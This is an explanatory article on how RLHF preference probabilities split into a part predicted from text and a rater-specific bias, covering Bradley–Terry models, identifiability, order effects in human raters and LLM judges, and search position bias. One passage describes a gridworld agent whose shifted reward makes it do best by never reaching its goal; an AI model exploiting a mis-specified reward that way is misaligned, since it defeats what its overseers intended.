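# Splitting human preference probabilities into a part predicted from the text and an unobserved bias term

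## What does it mean to split a preference probability into text features and a bias term?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after initial training to make the models' answers suit the people who read them. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and developers train the model on many of these choices. Two people may choose differently between the same two answers, and so may one person on two different days. Statisticians therefore describe a comparison by the probability that a given person, in given circumstances, picks one answer over the other.

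Splitting a preference probability means writing it as the sum of a part that one could in principle compute from the text and a remainder, which several papers call a bias, though the name is open to dispute. The remainder depends on things the text doesn't show, such as what the reader already knows, what they want the answer for, or how long they have been working. The split matters because the usual training method uses little besides the text and the preference labels.

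### How comparisons become a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Then they collect human comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. Last, they train the language model to produce responses that score well.

A comparison involves a query (x), which may be a whole conversation, two candidate responses (y and y′), and a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes the usual screen, which shows both responses and has the rater choose the better one. Developers often hire specialist vendors to collect these comparisons and agree on detailed written instructions with them beforehand. Chat products also sometimes show users two responses and log their choice.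 Some screens offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, others an eight-point scale without one. Even with these scales, developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training, which records whether y or y′ won.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the data sets available for analysis typically contain the query, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. They usually lack the rater's workload, breaks and earlier reading, which may well affect the label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats preference labels as judgments that depend on instructions, culture and time pressure, unlike the ground truth of a mathematical data set.

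The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of x and y into one number, r(x, y). To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.405 gives 0.6, and a lead of 1.386 gives 0.8. The probability depends only on the lead, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it, as Lambert notes.

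Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the procedure pushes the average loss down. Suppose a great many raters judge one pair and 60% of them pick y. Writing Δ for the lead of y over y′, the average loss on that pair is

−0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.6. With enough labels and flexibility, the reward model reproduces the proportion in the pool. A real reward model only approximates that proportion because it has to score all responses with one set of parameters.

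*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective for the last step. It rewards the language model for a high average score and subtracts a penalty, of strength λ, for the distance between the new distribution over responses and the old one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/λ) and rescales. A lead of Δ therefore multiplies the odds of y against y′ by e^(Δ/λ). With λ = 0.1, a lead of 0.405, which corresponds to a 60–40 preference, multiplies those odds by about 58, so small errors in the scores can cause large differences in behaviour.

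Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons. DPO inverts the solution just described to compute the score from the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) set out the algebra in *BA-DPO* and stress that DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. That assumption therefore has the same effect on rater differences in both methods.

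### Where the Bradley–Terry formula comes from

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley–Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The paper also collects more than a dozen separate arguments that lead to the formula.

The argument that bears most on the split is random utility. A rater attaches a value to each response, and the value is a score plus a random disturbance: r(x, y) + ε for one response and r(x, y′) + ε′ for the other. The rater picks the response with the higher value, so y wins whenever ε′ < ε + Δ. Now let the two disturbances be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape for which the chance of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Put v = e^(−ε). Then v has density e^(−v), and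 given v, the chance that ε′ stays below ε + Δ is exp(−v e^(−Δ)). Averaging over v gives

P(y beats y′) = ∫ e^(−v) exp(−v e^(−Δ)) dv = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. In other words, the difference of two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution. Normal disturbances lead instead to the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the two give very similar results in applications.

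Researchers disagree about what the disturbance is, mostly without saying so. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, describe a public utility that everyone shares plus a private utility for each person, so a lasting difference between two people is part of the disturbance. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give each rater their own utility function and add a fresh disturbance to it. Each rater then has their own probability of picking y, and the pool's probability is the average of these. The split needs this second model because it concerns the distance between one rater's probability and the part that the text fixes for everyone.

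### The split on two scales

Let p be the preference probability, the chance that a given rater in given circumstances picks y over y′. On the probability scale the split reads

p = g(x, y, y′) + b.

The text-predicted part, g, is the same for everyone who compares those two responses to that query. The residual, b, can change with the rater, the hour or the purpose. Until g is specified, the equation is true by definition, because any choice of g leaves some b. A natural choice for g is the average of p over the raters and circumstances that produced the data, which Dong and colleagues call the pooled win probability. With this choice, b averages zero over those raters and circumstances for every pair.

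Suppose one pair has g = 0.6. Half of the raters have p = 0.8, so their residual is +0.2, and the other half have p = 0.4, so theirs is −0.2. If 1,000 raters give one label each, y gets about 400 votes from the first half and 200 from the second. A standard reward model trained on these labels fits a probability of about 0.6, which matches none of the raters. It also ranks y above y′, although half of the raters prefer y′.

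Since p = g + b is a probability, it must stay between 0 and 1, which limits b. When g = 0.6, b can range from −0.6 to +0.4, and when g = 0.95, b cannot exceed +0.05. Swapping the two responses turns p into 1 − p and g into 1 − g, so b changes sign.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who argue that strain and distressing material could shift what raters reward, use an unstrained rater as the baseline instead of the pool average. Their equation is p_shift = p₀ + δ(x), where p₀ is the unstrained probability and δ is the shift. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, the pool average is p₀ + fδ(x). In one of their hypothetical examples, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, which moves an even split from 0.50 to 0.53. They propose an audit but do not measure an effect. Under the averaging convention, g would be 0.53, and b would be +0.12 for the strained raters and −0.03 for the others. The two conventions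 give different residuals for the same labels because one measures distance from the pool average and the other measures distance from a judgment that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk regard as undistorted. Whether data can determine how to divide the probability between g and b is the problem of identifiability.

The other version of the split works with log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), also called the logit of p:

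logit p = s(x, y) − s(x, y′) + β.

Here s is a score that depends on the text alone and β is the logit-scale bias. p stays between 0 and 1 for any value of β, which makes this form convenient for fitting. Ferrara and colleagues use a version in which each rater k has a number θ for how much that rater favours a chosen attribute of responses, such as length. Given a long response and a short one of equal merit, a rater with θ = 1 picks the long one with probability σ(1), about 0.73. When both responses are long, both get the bonus θ, so it cancels and β is zero.

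Ferrara and colleagues' model also shows that a taste shared by all raters belongs in g under the averaging convention, however undesirable it may be. If all raters favour length equally, for example, a model that reads only text can represent that preference completely, because length can be measured from the text. They prove that no language model that depends on the query and response alone can represent the part of θ in which raters differ from one another. Their use of "bias" covers both the shared taste and these differences, while the averaging convention puts only the differences in b.

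The two scales do not translate neatly into each other. A β of 0.5 lifts a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but lifts 0.95 only to 0.97. For the running example, with the text score set to match the pooled 0.6, the figures are these:

| Raters | p | b | logit p | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1.386 | +0.981 |
| Other half | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.405 | −0.811 |

The residuals average zero on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale. Making β average zero would require setting the lead of y to 0.490, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The size of the text part therefore depends slightly on the scale, even when every rater's p is known exactly.

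The log-odds form is also more restrictive, since it requires the text part to be a difference of two scores. Dong and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, where the pool prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time with probability 2/3. Score differences around this cycle must add up to zero, but the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, so no set of scores fits. The function g can represent the cycle because it can take any value for any pair. A reward model that can't fit the cycle makes an error about something the text determines, so that error is not part of b.

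Several statisticians developed the extra term to account for the order in which people tried samples in taste tests. According to Bradley's review, W. P. Harris added order effects to Thurstone's model in 1957. In 1975, R. J. Beaver and D. V. Gokhale did something similar for the Bradley–Terry model. In the notation of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model*, the items have positive strengths π₁ and π₂, and the chance of choosing the first becomes (π₁ + δ) / (π₁ + π₂). This is the ordinary probability plus an offset, an early formula similar to g + b. Standard software now routinely fits such terms. For example, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a package with options for order, home advantage and other contest-specific effects. Economists call the underlying formula the binary logit model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).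 Their random-utility tradition goes back to R. Duncan Luce in 1959 and Daniel McFadden in 1973.

### Observable to whom

Here "observable" means available to the reward model and the people who fit it, so a rater may know facts that count as unobserved. For example, a nurse who compares two answers about drug doses knows that she is a nurse, and she may know that she prefers the terser answer because she needs it in a hurry. If the data set holds only the query, the responses and her vote, both facts are unobserved. Anything that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's data is called hidden context.

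What counts as observable therefore depends on the data the model receives. If the nurse mentions her job in the query, it becomes part of x. Rater identifiers make stable differences between raters observable, but only if the developers feed them to the model. Behaviour can also become observable, for example when Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded raters' mouse movements and gaze while they read.

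Information can also be in the text but hard to extract. A subtle mistake in a proof is a property of y even if the reward model cannot detect it. Dong and colleagues treat this as information lost in the model's internal representation, which may map two different responses to the same point. A larger model could in principle avoid that loss, but it could not recover the nurse's job title, which is not in the text.

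### The residual and the noise in a single choice

A rater with p = 0.8 still picks y′ one time in five. This leftover randomness is choice noise, and it behaves like a coin with known odds. Code the label as 1 if the rater picks y and 0 otherwise. Then

label = g + b + choice noise.

If a rater in the first half of the example picks y, the sum is 1 = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2. If the same rater picks y′, it is 0 = 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.8. If this rater could judge the pair a hundred times under identical conditions, with no memory of earlier answers, about eighty of the votes would go to y. The choice noise, which is the last term in each sum, would average out, and the +0.2 bias term would remain.

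The variance of the labels divides the same way. A label that equals 1 with probability 0.6 has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The residual, which is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, contributes 0.04. Choice noise contributes the other 0.20, the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6. This five-sixths of the variance would remain even if the learner had all the information about each rater that p depends on.

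How much of the variation counts as choice noise depends on how finely one describes the circumstances. If p takes into account that the rater's attention lapsed in the second paragraph, some of the noise becomes part of the residual. In the extreme case, which Halpern and colleagues' notation assumes, each rater prefers one response or the other, and probability enters only through the random draw of a rater. A pooled 0.6 then means that 60% of raters have p = 1 and b = +0.4, while 40% have p = 0 and b = −0.6, and the residual accounts for the entire label variance of 0.24. At the opposite extreme, every rater has p = 0.6, and all the variation is choice noise. With one label per rater, both populations give a standard reward model the same 60–40 split of labels as the running example.

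Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes a similar case, which Bradley's review reprints. Two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The fitted strengths give one judge a 0.10 probability of preferring the first diet to the second, and the other a probability of 0.64. Fitting their pooled votes gives 0.37. The pooled data showed almost no effect of diet, with a chi-square statistic of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom. Analysing the same thirty votes separately by judge gave 9.58 on four degrees of freedom, and Bradley attributed the large total effect to the judges' disagreement.

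## When can the bias term be told apart from the part predicted by the text?

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call a preference model identifiable if, given infinitely many labels for every possible pair, every reward function that best fits the labels leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one. By a standard like this, some biases are easy to separate from the part predicted by the text, but others can't be separated however many comparisons people make. The answer also depends heavily on what g means, because researchers use two definitions and often confuse them.

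### Two definitions of g

The statistical definition is the averaging convention from the previous section, under which b averages zero for every text. Deviations from any average themselves average zero, so a zero average for b is no evidence that the raters were unbiased. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) derives the zero average of such deviations for test scores from the law of iterated expectation, the rule that averaging the group averages gives the overall average.

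Under the structural definition, g is the preference that someone intended to measure, such as the judgment of a rested reader or the average judgment of all users. We write this preference as g\* and the bias as b\* = p − g\*. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's unstrained probability p₀ is an example of g\*. The bias b\* need not average zero, and it may be mostly positive or mostly negative for certain texts.

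Labels alone determine g but not g\*. As labels accumulate on one text, the share that favours y approaches the average of p, which equals g\* plus the average of b\* for that text. Adding any function of the text to g\* and subtracting it from b\* leaves every p unchanged, so the probability of every possible set of labels is also unchanged. Recovering g\* therefore requires an assumption or a measurement that ties it to p.

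Economists face the same problem with the error term in a regression. In *On the Role of the Zero Conditional Mean Assumption for Causal Inference*, Crudu, Knaus and colleagues (2022) simulate wages that rise by 100 for each year of education and by 1,000 for each unit of ability, which the analyst does not observe. More able people stay in education longer, so each extra year goes with 0.25 units more ability. A regression of wages on education therefore gives an estimate of 100 + 1,000 × 0.25 = 350 per year, three and a half times the true effect, even though its errors meet the textbook condition of averaging zero at every level of education. The errors contain only the effect of the part of ability that education does not predict, and the coefficient includes the effect of the rest.

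Preference data can go wrong in the same way when users write the queries and also judge the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. As an invented example, suppose experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one with probability 0.8 and other users with probability 0.3. If experts write 90% of these queries, the labels give g = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, which a standard reward model would learn. If experts make up only 20% of all users and the developer wants the average over all users, g\* is 0.40. So b\* averages +0.35 on this text, and the two definitions rank the answers differently.

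Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions under which the observed average equals the average preference people would express if assigned the text. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to that text, the people who see a text must not differ systematically in their preferences from those who don't, and every combination of query and responses must have some chance of appearing. Showing the medical query to randomly chosen users would satisfy the second condition and bring the share down to 40%. Random assignment would not help a developer who defines g\* as the judgment of rested readers if all the raters were tired.

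### How the variance of the labels divides

With the statistical g, the variance of the labels splits into three parts:

Var(label) = Var(g) + Var(b) + E[p(1 − p)],

where E is the average over texts, raters and circumstances. To derive it, start from label = g + b + choice noise. Choice noise averages zero once the text and the circumstances are fixed, so it is uncorrelated with g and with b. The residual averages zero once the text is fixed, so it is uncorrelated with g. All the covariances vanish and the three variances add up. A single label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging this gives the last term. The structural version lacks this tidy form, because g\* and b\* may be correlated and twice their covariance then enters the sum.

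The running example has only one pair, so g does not vary and the variance splits as 0.24 = 0 + 0.04 + 0.20. Suppose the data also contain a second pair, which appears equally often and on which every rater has p = 0.9. The labels now have mean 0.75 and variance 0.1875. The difference between the two values of g contributes 0.0225 of this variance, the residual contributes 0.02, and choice noise contributes 0.145.

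We can estimate Var(g) if several people label each pair. The other two terms are harder to estimate because identical raters and sharply divided ones can produce the same data when each rater gives only one label, as the previous section showed. The impossibility results for pools of mixed raters arise from the same ambiguity.

We can tell the bias term apart from the part predicted by the text if the same rater labels the same pair twice. The table shows what would happen if every rater did this, with no memory of the first answer and no change in circumstances.

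| Pool, each with 60% of labels for y | y twice | y′ twice | One of each | Var(b) | Choice noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Half at 0.8, half at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% at 1, 40% at 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

A rater who labels twice gives one label of each kind with probability 2p(1 − p), so the choice noise is half the share of mixed answers. Subtracting this noise from 0.24 leaves the variance of b.

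Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, work out how far this method goes. They consider a large set of coins with unknown odds, each flipped t times, and prove that the flips carry information about only the first t moments of the odds, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. One label per rater thus gives the mean, and two give the variance as well. The full distribution of p remains uncertain. With t flips per coin, any method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some distributions, however many coins there are. (The error here is the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one must shift the estimated probabilities to turn them into the true ones.)

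For instance, suppose the running example's raters are replaced with a pool in which three quarters have p = 0.6, one eighth have p = 1 and one eighth have p = 0.2. The mean is still 0.6 and the variance is still 0.04. Both pools are symmetric around 0.6, so their third moments also match. Even three labels per rater could not distinguish them, although the original pool is split into two camps and the new one mostly agrees. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) also uses several labels per example, which it calls a snapshot, to separate kinds of uncertainty in classifiers. As the snapshot grows, it amounts to observing the label probabilities directly.

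In practice, people remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are and inflates the estimate of Var(b). Waiting a week between labels reduces this problem but also changes the circumstances, so the two labels share only the lasting part of b, such as a taste for short answers. The effect of one tiring afternoon would then count as choice noise.

These variance shares can also limit the damage when g\* is out of reach. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, compare a "short" regression, which leaves out the hidden variables, with a "long" one that includes them. If R is the share of the leftover variance in the outcome that the hidden variables explain, and D is the share they explain of the leftover variance in the feature of interest, the two estimates of the feature's effect differ by at most

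√(R × D / (1 − D)) × S,

where S is the ratio of the two leftover standard deviations. Suppose the feature is whether y is the answer with headings, which is true of half the pairs. Hidden context explains 0.04 / 0.24, or a sixth, of the leftover label variance in the running example. If it also explained a tenth of the variance in the feature, the bound would be about 0.13. An apparent effect of 0.15 on the choice probability could then be as small as 0.02. Repeated labels help to estimate R, but D calls for a judgment about how strongly the hidden context influences which texts people see.

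### Which offsets comparisons can recover

On the log-odds scale, a bias is an offset, and whether one can recover it depends on how it varies across the comparisons.

An offset that depends only on the query doesn't affect which response people choose. If every response to query x gets the same bonus h(x), the bonus cancels in the lead of y over y′, r(x, y) + h(x) − r(x, y′) − h(x). Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that one can therefore shift the reward by any function of the query without changing how well it fits the data. This is mostly harmless for a chatbot that gives one response per query, because the final training step also uses only the lead between responses to the same query. However, if an answer to one query scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, the first answer isn't necessarily better.

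The same ambiguity can cause harm in other tasks. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step doesn't change any comparison between equally long stretches of behaviour, but the agent now gains one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

An order effect is recoverable because the same two responses can appear in both orders. Let Δ be the lead of y and let β be the bonus for whichever response comes first. Then

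logit p(y first) = Δ + β and logit p(y second) = Δ − β.

When raters see the two responses in both orders, Δ is half the sum of the two log-odds of choosing y, and β is half their difference. Suppose raters choose y 70% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.847 and −0.201, so the true lead Δ is about 0.32 and the order effect β is about 0.52. Without the order effect, y would win with probability 0.58. A developer who had only collected ratings with y second would have concluded that y was slightly worse.

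Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this model for LLM judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of human raters. They give each judge its own order effect, β, and prove exactly when the data determine it. Showing a pair in both orders is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose a judge compares three responses, with each pair shown in only one order: A before B, B before C and C before A. When the three log-odds are added, the score differences cancel and leave 3β. Any other choice of order within each pair also works, because an odd number of offsets of +β or −β cannot cancel.

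Some common designs cannot separate the bias term from the part predicted by the text. If a company always shows its new model's answers first and its old model's second, the order offsets cancel around every closed loop of comparisons, so the order effect cannot be distinguished from an advantage of the new model. Ordinary preference data, with two new responses for every query, contain no triangles of comparisons, so a reward model with a free score for every response needs pairs shown in both orders.

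Order effects among LLM judges are large enough to matter. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted an order term for fifteen judges and found values from −2.40, a strong preference for the second answer, to +1.74. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with every comparison in both orders. They then used five order-sensitive judges to simulate a data set in which only 5% of comparisons were swapped. Fits that pooled the judges and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while fits with an order term stayed stable.

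The hardest offsets to recover are those that travel with a response. A long answer is long in either position and against every opponent. Xu and colleagues write the log-odds of choosing a over b as

θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ,

where θ is quality, x is an observable feature such as elaboration, c is the judge's bias toward that feature and κ is the order effect. Now replace every θ by θ + δx and c by c − δ, for any number δ. The two changes cancel in every comparison. If a long answer leads an otherwise similar short one by 1, its quality lead may be 1 with no length bias, 0.2 with a bias of 0.8, or −0.5 with a bias of 1.5. The comparisons determine only the total, θ + cx, together with the order effect.

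Xu and colleagues tested how exact this indeterminacy is. They held c fixed at each of a range of values, fitted the qualities freely, and recorded the highest log-likelihood, a measure of fit. In all 48 pools of ordinary comparisons, the fit was the same to four decimal places at every value of c, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change that. Standard software still reports an estimate of c because it adds a prior, a mild assumption about which values are likely. Adding the prior in effect means assuming that quality is unrelated to length, so whatever part of the total rises with length is counted as bias.

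Correcting judges' scores for elaboration assumes that elaboration is unrelated to quality, which is sometimes true. Xu and colleagues built test answers in which elaboration had nothing to do with correctness, and for five cheap judges the correction raised the share of the best answers they recovered by 0.20 to 0.32. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same correction lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43. A simple rule that used as few as ten trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction never applied it wrongly in 6,000 trials, but it missed many cases where the correction would have helped.

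Changing the design helps separate bias from quality more than enlarging the sample does. Xu and colleagues wrote the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and assigned both versions the same quality, θ. When the two versions are compared, θ cancels and the log-odds reduce to the bias term c plus the order effect. The log-likelihood now varied with c, by 10.8 units with 8 base contents and by 172.7 with 40. The design works because the researchers assumed in advance that elaboration adds no quality. Someone who thinks elaboration helps readers would reject the shared θ, and the same data would then measure the value of elaboration plus any bias toward it.

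Under the statistical definition, g includes any preference for length that all raters share, so the issue doesn't arise. The indeterminacy is in g\*, which depends on how much of that preference the developer wants to keep.

### What search engines learned about the same problem

Companies that rank search results have dealt with a similar sum for years. People click a result partly because it is relevant and partly because it is near the top. Additive two-tower models, which Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse, write the probability of a click as

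σ(θ_k + γ_{q,d}),

where θ_k is the bonus for position k and γ_{q,d} is the relevance of document d to query q. Two neural networks, the "towers", estimate the terms. The company trains them together and then ranks with the relevance tower alone.

If each document appears in only one position, one can raise the bias term θ_k for position k by any amount and lower the relevance of every document there by the same amount. The click probabilities stay the same, but the ranking may change. If a document appears in both position 1 and position 2, the shifts at those positions must be equal. Suppose we link two positions whenever some document has appeared in both. If these links connect all the positions, directly or through other positions, then every position must have the same shift, even if no document has appeared in all of them. Fixing θ₁ = 0 removes this common shift.

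Hager and colleagues prove that similar documents can substitute for identical ones in separating bias from relevance. Suppose the relevance tower computes a continuous function of document features, and documents with nearly the same features appear at two positions. Their relevance must then be nearly equal, so the shifts at the two positions must be nearly equal too. This is encouraging for reward models, which also score responses through shared features and whose training data rarely repeat a pair.

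The bias term can be told apart from the part predicted by the text only if the model describes the behaviour well. Hager and colleagues show that the ranking system that positioned the documents does not affect the estimates when the model is identifiable and can match the true click probabilities. When the model can't match them, and its errors are related to where documents appear, the estimates of position bias are distorted. In their simulations this happened when they fitted a linear model to nonlinear behaviour, and when the ranking system used features that the two-tower model lacked. The distortion grew as the ranking became less random.

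The same reasoning applies to groups of raters. Let k now stand for a group and θ_k for how much that group favours the longer response. If doctors judge only medical queries and cooks judge only recipes, a preference for long medical answers could come from the answers or from the doctors. Having both groups judge some of the same pairs, or very similar ones, would reveal the difference between their tastes. But even with more raters, the data can't determine the taste for length that all groups share, just as they can't determine a shift common to all positions. Raising every θ_k by the same amount and lowering the scores of long responses to match would fit the data equally well. This matters more for raters because it changes the ranking of responses, whereas a shift common to all positions leaves the ranking of documents unchanged.

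### Why averaging over the bias flattens the log-odds

Even a bias that favours neither response on average changes how often each response is chosen in the pooled data. If y scores 1 higher than the other response, an unbiased rater picks it with probability 0.73. If half the raters have an offset of +1 and the other half −1, the first half pick y with probability σ(2) = 0.88 and the second half with probability σ(0) = 0.50. The average is 0.69, lower than 0.73, because the logistic curve is steeper near zero, so the −1 offset lowers the probability more than the +1 offset raises it.

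Cai and colleagues prove that such an average is always closer to 0.5 than the unbiased probability, unless the lead is zero. The result holds for any distribution of β that is symmetric around zero, because such a distribution consists of matched offsets like these. If β follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the pooled probability is about 0.70, which corresponds to a lead of 0.83 instead of 1. Averaging a judge's answers over both orders also pulls the probability toward 0.5. For a judge with an order effect of −2.40, a true probability of 0.73 becomes 0.58, although the better answer still comes out ahead.

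*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives an example in which a hidden yes-or-no factor divides people into two equally large groups. Their untreated probabilities of an outcome are 0.18 and 0.62, and treatment raises the log-odds by 1 in each group. Averaged over the groups, the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, a log-odds increase of only 0.79. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and it happens even though the hidden factor is unrelated to who gets treated. Similarly, an improvement to a response that raises every rater's log-odds of preferring it by 1 would appear smaller in pooled labels.

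The flattening shrinks large and small leads by different proportions. With the normal β, a lead of 1 shrinks to 0.83, while a lead of 2 shrinks to 1.69, slightly more than twice 0.83. If three responses are spaced one unit apart, the fitted scores therefore can't match all three pooled comparisons exactly, although the error here is tiny.

Careless answering also pulls choices toward 0.5, but it follows a different formula. Suppose that with probability λ a rater ignores the text and picks at random. Then

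p = (1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2.

With λ = 0.15, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.70, the same as with the normal β. The two models give different probabilities for pairs with larger leads.

| Lead of y | No bias | Normal β, standard deviation 1 | 15% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Random answers cap p, here at 0.925, however bad the other response is. With the normal β, the pooled probability still approaches 1, and the fitted lead is at most about 0.5 below the true lead. Pairs with an obvious winner, such as a sensible answer against gibberish, are therefore the best for detecting random answering, while close pairs provide almost no evidence of it.

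An additive β shifts an individual rater's choice probability most when the responses are evenly matched, and it can make the rater more likely to pick the worse one. By contrast, a rater who sometimes answers at random still picks the better response more often than not, and on an evenly matched pair has the same choice probabilities as a careful rater. If every rater has the same λ, the distortion from random answers depends only on the text and belongs to the statistical g. If some raters are more careless than others, the differences between them enter b and are largest on the pairs where the text gives the clearest answer.

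## What outside the text changes which response people prefer?

An influence is part of b only if it varies, because anything that affects all raters alike is part of the statistical g. For example, instructions are part of b when a developer merges data from two vendors that train their raters differently, but not when every rater follows the same instructions. It therefore matters whether each influence varies with the rater, the occasion, or the interface and terms of the task.

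| Influence | Varies mainly with | Evidence from people comparing AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Display order | Interface | Average lean of 5 percentage points or less, with a confound |
| Layout | Interface | An experiment with 160 people |
| Knowledge, values, background | Rater | Indirect |
| Unwritten goal | Occasion | No direct measurement |
| Instructions and training | Terms of the task | Differences between projects, with confounds |
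| Payment | Terms of the task | No measurement |
| Changes of mind on the same pair | Occasion | 75 repeated comparisons by ten people |
| Attention | All of these | No direct measurement |

### Display order

A rater who reads two responses may remember the second one better, or may settle on the first and skim the second. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* data set (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. After averaging, the second response won 41.6% of the tasks, the first won 36.5%, and the rest were tied. If order caused the whole gap, it would shift the log-odds by log(41.6/36.5), or about 0.13, which is only enough to reverse a near tie. But stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also got the higher score more often when raters scored helpfulness separately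 (39.3% against 33.9%), which could mean that those responses were better or that order affected these scores too.

The lean toward one position was nearly absent in the larger follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), where the mean answer over 40,476 samples was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3. Order could still affect individual raters, since those who favour the first response and those who favour the second may cancel out in the average. Showing the same raters the same pairs in both orders would test this, but neither paper reports doing so.

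Order matters more in some other tasks. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) examines a change at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In August 2009 the sites stopped listing equally scored answers by date and began to shuffle them. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers, so it may be weaker when people compare only two responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They took the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave position as a reason.

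In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, LLM judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that language models favour the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones, a pattern its authors had not seen reported in people. Results from LLM judges therefore can't substitute for missing evidence about people.

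### The rater's knowledge, values and background

Raters may know different facts, hold different values or read the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so the misunderstanding would look like a stable difference in taste even if they were asked again.

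Raters disagree. In the 2024 NVIDIA data, agreement on the raw answers was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more). Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers per task. They dropped the 10% of tasks where those three were still far apart and another 22% where the answers averaged to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.878. These rules remove a task with the answers −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example. Such filtering makes the residual look much smaller in the finished data than it was among the raters.

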